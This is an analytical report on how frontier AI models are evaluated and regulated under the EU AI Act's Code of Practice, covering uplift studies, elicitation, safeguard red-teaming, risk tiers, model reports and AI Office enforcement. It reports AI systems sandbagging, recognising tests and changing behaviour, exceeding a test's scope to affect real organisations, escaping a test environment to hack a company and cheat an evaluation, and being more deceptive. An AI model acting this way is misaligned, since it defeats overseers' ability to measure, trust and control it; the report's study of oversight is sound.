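A human uplift study measures the model's contribution most directly. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task and internet access, but only one group may use the model. The difference in success rates between the groups is the uplift. Suppose 12 of 30 people succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the study cannot rule out either no effect or a very large one. With 120 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about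 9 to 31 points. A developer that ran the smaller study could accurately report "no statistically significant uplift", but readers could easily mistake this for evidence of safety.

The comparison group matters as much as the sample size. If its members may use last year's model, the study measures only what the new model adds to the old one. Each study in a series could then find a small increase while the total kept growing, so a provider should keep at least one comparison with people who use no language model.

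### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the tests of its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how hard each is to achieve.

Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. The Code's examples of how to achieve this include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test under different conditions. Refusals are a common threat to internal validity. If a model declines to answer a virology question because it sounds dangerous, an automatic scorer may mark the refusal as a wrong answer, making the model appear to know less than it does. Under the Code, evaluators should therefore have enough engineering support to check the outputs for refusals and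 software bugs.

External validity means that a test result is a usable guide to what the model does outside the test. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run influence campaigns. This version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, because models now score near the top of the test and because the targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but if results against simulated people cannot show that a model is dangerous, they cannot show that it is safe either, and the provider still needs a test that can tell which it is.

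Reproducibility means that someone who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Anthropic recently updated its software for a virology test that includes images. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. That is probably right, so a gap of three or four points on this test is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

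### Elicitation

A test result can be valid in all these respects and still understate what a model can do for a more determined user. Elicitation means trying to bring out the model's full abilities. Testers can allow more computing time per answer, try better prompts, or give the model tools such as a browser and a command line. They can also add a scaffold, software that lets the model plan, carry out steps and correct its mistakes. For dangerous subjects, they often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

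The Code sets two minimum standards for this effort. First, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the scenario. A lone amateur might only write prompts, while an organised group might build its own scaffold, or fine-tune the model if it can obtain the parameters. Second, testers must test the model in the way people are likely to use it. If customers will connect it to software that works unattended for hours, a test with one question and one answer is not enough.

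The CV firm has less of this problem because it tests its tool in the configuration it sells. A better prompt that no employer will ever use is irrelevant to the tool's accuracy, but for the model's developer, a better prompt may be the most important finding of the evaluation.

Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

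Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic researchers looked for signs of this inside the successor model, Mythos 5.2, during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, they found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the results. A provider could at least run the same scenario in more and less realistic forms and publish both scores.

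### What sixty failures can rule out

Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures does not prove that a model cannot do something. Suppose the developer gives the model a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate per attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^60

Setting the probability of 60 straight failures equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. At any lower success rate, that probability would be above 5%, so the test cannot exclude a success rate of up to 4.9% at 95% confidence.

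Someone misusing the model can also try more than once. At a success rate of 4.9%, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%. The table shows how many failed attempts in a row a developer needs to support a stronger claim.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | More than 99% |
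| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

These percentages are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. They also apply only if the misuser recognises a success. Someone who asks for working attack software can run each version and keep the one that works, but testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks per attempt, so 20 tries are much less useful there.

The assumption that attempts are independent is the weaker one. If a model keeps making the same mistake, 20 attempts may help a misuser little more than one would. But the developer's 60 attempts may likewise all fail because of a single poor prompt. An attacker with a better prompt would then have a different success rate, which the test did not measure. A developer should therefore vary its prompts, tools and testers as well as increase the number of attempts.

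### Testing the safeguards under attack

Providers often argue that a capable model is acceptable because its safeguards prevent misuse. The more a provider relies on that argument, the more thoroughly Appendix 3 requires it to test the safeguards. The provider must examine whether they work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the team had stopped after five hours, it might have found the safeguards effective. Testers should therefore report how long they worked, how skilled they were and how many attempts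 they made.

The number of attempts matters especially when attacks are automated. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.5% of harmful requests. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 varied requests has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider suspends the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, although the attacker may open more accounts. The block rate is the same in both cases, so testers have to attack the whole system, including the monitoring and account suspensions.

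### Staff, time and outside evaluators

The Code requires testing teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Holding a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years indicates that a tester is qualified. The teams need adequate computing power, information such as earlier test results, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning and internal states. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. This period is indicative, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code, but the provider should be able to explain why it was long enough.

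Access to a model without safeguards can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation of Mythos 5 in which the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on. The model was supposed to retrieve a file from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. The Code requires providers to consider the security risks of heightened access, and the incident shows why this must include the test environment. The incident also provided evidence of the model's propensities that could not have been obtained by counting retrieved files.

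In addition to running its own tests, the provider must have qualified outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, because it could then train its next model on the questions and make the test useless.

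A provider does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one the provider has already assessed. The second is when the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it found, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

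The second exemption could become more important. The experts who led drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but noted estimates that hundreds of models would cross the compute threshold within a few years. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a provider that offers them little time or money may find none. An assessor should look at the terms of the public call as well as its length.

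After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### How eight developers compared in 2025

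In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation and outside testing with the Code's requirements. It used published documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods | Outside evaluators | Longest continuous outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reported | AISI and Apollo Research | Not given |
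| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Reported | Nine named organisations | More than 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported | Yes, but unnamed | More than 3 and up to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned | Yes, but unnamed | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not given |
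| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not given |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not given |

A company may have done work listed as "Not mentioned", but outsiders cannot credit it for tests it does not describe. Even the three companies that reported their elicitation methods differed in how much detail they gave. Anthropic linked specific techniques to specific tests, such as helpful-only versions for biology. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts, between 10 and 50 in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI listed its techniques but did not say which evaluations used each one, so readers could not judge whether a low score came from a serious effort.

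The outside tests varied just as much. Outside evaluators of GPT-5 had at most three weeks (15 business days) of continuous access before release, which is less than the Code's indicative period. xAI gave evaluators more than five weeks but did not name them, so readers cannot check their independence. Google DeepMind's evaluators chose their own methods, but the company paid them, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Payment for a single job does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but leaving the conclusions to the provider's staff is harder to reconcile with the purpose of an outside evaluation.

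The comparison dates from nine months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and practice may have improved since. But access times can still be short. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to assess the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). Its assessment was an informed second opinion, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR received no payment. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

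### The biological evaluation of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 shows what a full evaluation involves. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's internal compliance framework, which it wrote partly to meet the Code, covers both. Evidence about the model's capabilities applies to both products, but Anthropic has to test each product's safeguards separately.

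Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic treated earlier models as having reached CB-1, so the main question was whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2.

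The testers used several versions of the model. Anthropic took several of the results for the tests with people and the automated CB-1 tests from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions much.

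In the expert red-teaming, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. The experts rated most of the scenarios largely feasible.

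A sample of three chemists is too small to show why their ratings differed so widely. The third chemist may have judged more strictly or been less skilled at getting useful answers out of the model. In the second case, the lowest rating would reflect a failure of elicitation and would be the least informative.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. Every team had the model and an expert in using it. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the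 task without the model. These results are suggestive, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise was not strictly an uplift study. The generalists might have come close to the specialists even without the model if the task required little specialist knowledge.

The automated tests produced these results:

| Test | Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
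| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 human participants; then the best participant | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble | Better than a simple use of an existing protein model | Better |

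The first three tests concern CB-1, and the last two concern CB-2. The RNA and virus-shell tests used unpublished data, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The DNA test provides the weakest evidence. Anthropic warns that the test's scoring may reject some workable designs and accept some that would not function, and it plans to stop using the test.

Mythos 5.1 therefore passed at least the first benchmark in four of the five tests, including both CB-2 tests. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because it regards passing those two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on the human testers' reports. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design. It extended weak plans instead of challenging them, sometimes misrepresented findings in the literature, and gave figures that turned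 out to be guesses. People with enough expertise caught such errors, while others carried them forward. These faults make the model a poor replacement for a specialist, although it can save one a lot of time.

The main doubt is that the red team used a helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects the faults are somewhat more pronounced than in the final one. Anthropic also reports that better prompts and scaffolds partly remedy these faults. Some of the evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 may therefore reflect incomplete elicitation. Anthropic responds that it saw similar weaknesses in the final version and that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort, but it acknowledges that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. Repeating the expert sessions with a helpful-only version of the final model would have settled more than another automated test.

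MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, also examines the choice of tests. It traces the newest automated CB-2 test, the RNA task, to a May 2026 system card. Mythos 5.1 already matches strong human participants on that task, so later models will need harder tests for the scores to show anything about how far they are from CB-2.

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards, as before. Before release, METR (2026) again evaluated the model's ability to do AI research and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer or person can verify.

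Anthropic enlarged the exercise with teams for its biological evaluation, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

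Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached CB-2, but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion. The two measures could soon conflict. If the next model saved a team 30 working days but its best plan still scored 3 for feasibility, these figures would not show whether it had reached CB-2.

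## From evaluation results to a release decision and a report

Providers use risk levels, which the Code of Practice calls "systemic risk tiers", to decide from test results whether to release a model. CB-1 and CB-2, the thresholds in Anthropic's biological evaluation, are examples. Commitment 4 in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each provider to define its own tiers, describe how it will use them, and justify why a model that passes poses an acceptable risk.

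### Defining the risk levels

For each of the four specified risks, such as cyber offence, the provider has to define levels that meet these conditions:

- They describe what a model can do, although the provider may add propensities or risk estimates.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them lies above what the model has reached.

The provider may use other criteria for a risk it found in its own search, such as large-scale discrimination, if levels do not suit that risk.

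The last condition ensures that the provider has always defined a risk level above the one its model has reached. If a future Anthropic model reached CB-2, the company would have to define a higher level before it could finish the assessment. Making the levels measurable is harder. No single score shows whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic relied mainly on experts' impressions when it decided that Mythos 5.1 could not. Anthropic could make CB-2 easier to check by announcing in advance, for example, that it will treat the level as reached once two biologists rate the model's help at 4 out of 4.

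The provider writes its levels into a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risks across all its models. The Framework also describes the safeguards needed at each level and estimates when one of the provider's models will exceed the highest level reached so far. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of final approval. It must review the Framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works.

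### From an estimate to a decision

The release decision depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the provider has to estimate its probability and severity. A model that reaches a risk level may still be safe enough to release. Anthropic, for example, has released models at CB-1 with safeguards.

Suppose a developer expects 50 groups a year to seek its model's help with a biological attack. It estimates that 2% of them will get past the safeguards and 1% of those will cause a catastrophe they could not have caused otherwise. The expected number of catastrophes is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. If the developer's limit is 0.02 a year, the model passes. But attack tests can inform only the 2% estimate. The other two figures are largely guesses, and if 200 groups tried instead of 50, the result would be 0.04 and the model would fail. Describing the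 risk in words instead would avoid false precision, but it would also hide from readers how much the estimate depends on guesses.

The Code therefore requires a safety margin. It does not specify a size, but the provider has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail.

Weak elicitation can change the result. Suppose a developer sets a risk level at a 50% success rate on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and its model scores 38%, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 6 points. After each of the developer's last three releases, outside users found prompts that raised the score by about 10 points. Adding 6 points for statistical uncertainty and 10 for weak elicitation gives 54%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the level. The Code specifically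 mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, so providers have a reason to record how wrong their earlier tests were.

Safeguard failures can matter even more. If someone published a technique that let 40% of the groups bypass the safeguards instead of 2%, the expected number of catastrophes would rise to 0.2 a year, ten times the developer's limit. A margin that covers only a doubling of the bypass rate would be too small unless the developer could quickly detect and block such a technique.

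The provider must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, together create about a 4% chance of catastrophe a year.

If any risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before it continues to develop, use or sell the model. A company that follows the Code therefore cannot keep an unacceptable model for its own staff to use.

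### Who decides inside the company

Commitment 8 requires the provider to allocate responsibility for these judgements. The Code presumes that one arrangement is sufficient, in which a board committee oversees risk management and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run the business that produces them. An internal auditor or similar person gives the board an independent view of whether the arrangement works.

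These people also need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The Code does not specify which of these people takes the release decision, and it gives the risk officer no veto. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report for the European Commission, finds that the rules on dividing responsibilities need more clarification than the rest of Commitment 8, and offers providers a checklist. An outsider assessing a release should ask whether the risk officer agreed with it and, if not, what happened.

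### Should providers write their own criteria?

One argument for leaving the criteria to providers is that nobody has an established method for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Tests also soon become too easy, and a legal threshold based on Anthropic's RNA test would already need replacing. Another argument is that providers know their models better than any regulator does. They have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, which can compare companies' frameworks and challenge a weak one.

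Critics can reply that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also earns money from releasing it. It could set a risk level very high, choose a thin margin, or rewrite the criteria when a model is about to fail. The Code only partly limits such rewriting. A provider must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, and at least two weeks before release. It may still update the Framework after seeing test results if it records what it changed and why. The high-risk tier is stricter on paper, because Article 9 requires the CV firm to test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

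Decisions are also hard to compare when developers write their own criteria for risks that the public would bear. A developer with a limit of 0.02 catastrophes a year could release the model in the example above, while one with a limit of 0.005 would have to withhold an identical model.

The scientific argument justifies flexibility about tests much better than flexibility about the limit. Expertise in virology or machine learning helps a company choose a good test, but gives it no special authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe other people should accept. The Commission could set a common limit and leave the tests to providers. Because the risk estimates rest on guesses, a company could still adjust its guesses to meet the limit, but the AI Office could then compare them with competitors' guesses.

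### Models that are similarly safe or safer

A provider can avoid some of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than what Appendix 2 of the Code calls a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full process with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. Finally, the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

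The new model then qualifies, for a particular risk, if three conditions are met. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way in which the harm could happen. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. Third, the provider must know of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

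Suppose a developer releases a smaller, cheaper model and gets these scores:

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 71 | 69 |
| Biological risk | 58 | 57 |
| Cyber offence | 44 | 49 |

The new model could qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence, even though it is less capable overall. The developer could then skip outside evaluation for biological risk but would still need it for cyber offence.

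The comparison fails if the benchmarks are too easy. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder tasks, so an assessor should check that the reference model scored well below the maximum. Small increases could also accumulate. If model B scores half a point above model A and C half a point above B, each step may look negligible. The Code does not clearly prevent a provider from using B as the reference for C, so the safest practice is to compare every new model with A.

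A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference model even if no one has assessed it under the Code. The most capable models have improved a lot since then, so this mainly helps providers of less capable models. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because users discover a dangerous ability, the provider relying on it has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

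### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the biological example, one condition could be a bypass rate above 4%, because the estimate would then reach the developer's limit. The AI Office could not later check a vague condition such as "a major change in the threat landscape".

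The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, the provider describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the scores with human results where possible. The provider also reports how risky the model is with safeguards in place and how risky it is when someone draws out its full abilities, so that a reader can see how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards.

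For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can reveal a large error but will often miss a smaller one. If an automatic scorer had wrongly counted refusals as failures in 10% of the runs, five samples would include at least one such run only 41% of the time. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can request more samples, and an assessor who suspects a scoring problem should request them before relying on the average score.

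The provider must attach any available reports by outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show that it qualified for an exemption. It also describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

The Act requires less than the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that every provider of a systemic-risk model must keep, whether or not it has signed the Code.

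| | Annex XI | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Strategies, results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations | All relevant results, with scoring, elicitation and human comparisons |
| Raw outputs | No explicit requirement | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation |
| Attack tests | Measures for internal or external testing, where applicable | Results, along with the safeguards and their limitations |
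| Reasons for release | No explicit requirement | Justification, safety margins and the conditions that would undermine it |
| Delivery to the AI Office | On request | By release, with a possible delay |

A provider that meets only Annex XI could document a dangerous result accurately without explaining why it released the model anyway. Article 55 still requires the provider to assess and mitigate the risk, but the AI Office would have to ask for the reasoning behind the release.

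Even signatories can release a model without the AI Office's approval. They must provide the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. In that case they must send an interim report without delay, giving their reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The full test results could therefore arrive three weeks after the public has started using the model. By contrast, when a high-risk system needs a notified body, that body examines the evidence before the system goes on the market.

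The public sees less than the AI Office. Providers must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information from it.

### When the report needs an update

A provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. This may happen because the provider trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it use more computing power per answer. It may also happen without any change to the model, for example when a serious incident or near miss involves a similar model, or when researchers develop a much better test.

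If the provider deliberately makes such a change, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Suppose the developer connects its model to a tool that runs code, and the cyber score rises from 44% to 57%. Although the model's parameters haven't changed, the 44% result no longer describes what customers can do with it.

For its most capable models, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities, and access to tools and other resources have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each updated report must include a log of what changed and why. These rules help an assessor match a result to a model version, which is often difficult when a company improves a model under the same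 name.

### Signatories and the companies that did not sign

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, has signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the listed companies signed for the transparency and copyright chapters, since the safety chapter matters only to the few that develop the most advanced models.

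Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not among the Code's signatories. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also published the least evidence, reporting nothing about elicitation or outside evaluators.

A company that has not signed the Code must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". It may use different tests and a different kind of report, but the Code's voluntary status does not excuse it from answering questions about biological risk. The most practical approach is to go through the Code measure by measure and show what the company did instead. For instance, if it used no outside evaluators, it could give the AI Office enough data and access to repeat the internal tests.

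The European Commission has said it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a signature is not evidence about any model, so an assessor still has to read the results.

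### What the AI Office can demand

If a provider's account does not satisfy the AI Office, the Act gives the Commission a series of powers:

1. **Documents and information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.
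2. **Evaluation.** The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

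Article 93 allows a request to reduce a systemic risk only if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider's test results cannot replace that evaluation, however alarming they are. A request to restrict or withdraw a model only has to be necessary and appropriate.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before using any of these powers. If, during that dialogue, the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour without a formal finding against them.

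The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can fine a company for deliberately or negligently breaching the Act, refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these, although Christoph gives a lower one for refusing information or access. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the commitments the company made under the Code.

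### The first requests and the staff to read the answers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, did not find them simple. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether they belong in the systemic-risk tier, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

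Christoph had argued in May that early requests to all signatories would establish a routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. The AI Office acted within three weeks, without waiting for a disaster. But a request for documents shows only what providers have written down, so someone has to test a model again to find out whether it would perform better with better elicitation.

That work would fall mainly to the AI Office's safety unit, which is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit in July. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official's figure of 38, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 more people,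 but according to Soares the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

If testing one risk took four people 20 business days, testing a model for all four specified risks would take 320 person-days. With 38 people working 220 days a year, the unit could test about 26 models annually if it did nothing else. It also has to read Model Reports, prepare requests and talk to providers, so it can probably check selected results but not repeat every provider's evaluation. The power to appoint outside experts helps, although those experts may already work for the providers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing.

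Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning of them yet. This is sensible advice given the size of the unit, since a thorough check of one leading model would reveal more than a superficial review of twenty reports.

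An incident in July showed another limit on supervision. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their own evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Signatories of the Code, however, agree to assess and reduce risks during development too, and to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. A company that has not signed the Code would have more room to argue that an accident during testing was outside the AI Office's authority.

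### How test results stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

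OpenAI reportedly held the model back because of its own standards, not EU law. The AI Office had sent its requests about a month earlier, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced the decision. OpenAI has signed the Code, which would have required it to hold the model back if it judged the risk of losing control unacceptable. But it could have made the same decision without the Code, and nothing reported about the case shows whether the Code influenced it.

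The reported problems were also propensities. The Code requires providers to define risk levels in terms of capabilities, but including propensities is optional. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still deceive its users more often than its predecessor did. A provider that defined its loss-of-control risk levels by capability alone might therefore have released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

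Providers owe the AI Office a Model Report when they put a model on the market, so they do not owe one for a shelved model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anyone assessing it should ask for the earlier failed tests as well as the new ones, and find out what OpenAI changed in between. If OpenAI trained the later model on situations resembling the tests, a better score might show only that it had learned to behave well in those situations. Assessors would need scenarios that were not used in training to tell whether the model had become less deceptive.

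## Using a model's test results for a high-risk system

The developer of the CV firm's rented model has already tested it, with more money and expertise than the firm has. The Act does not forbid the firm from attaching the developer's public safety report to its technical documentation and citing it wherever the firm's own evidence is weak. But the developer tested for large-scale harm, not for inaccurate or unfair rankings of job applicants.

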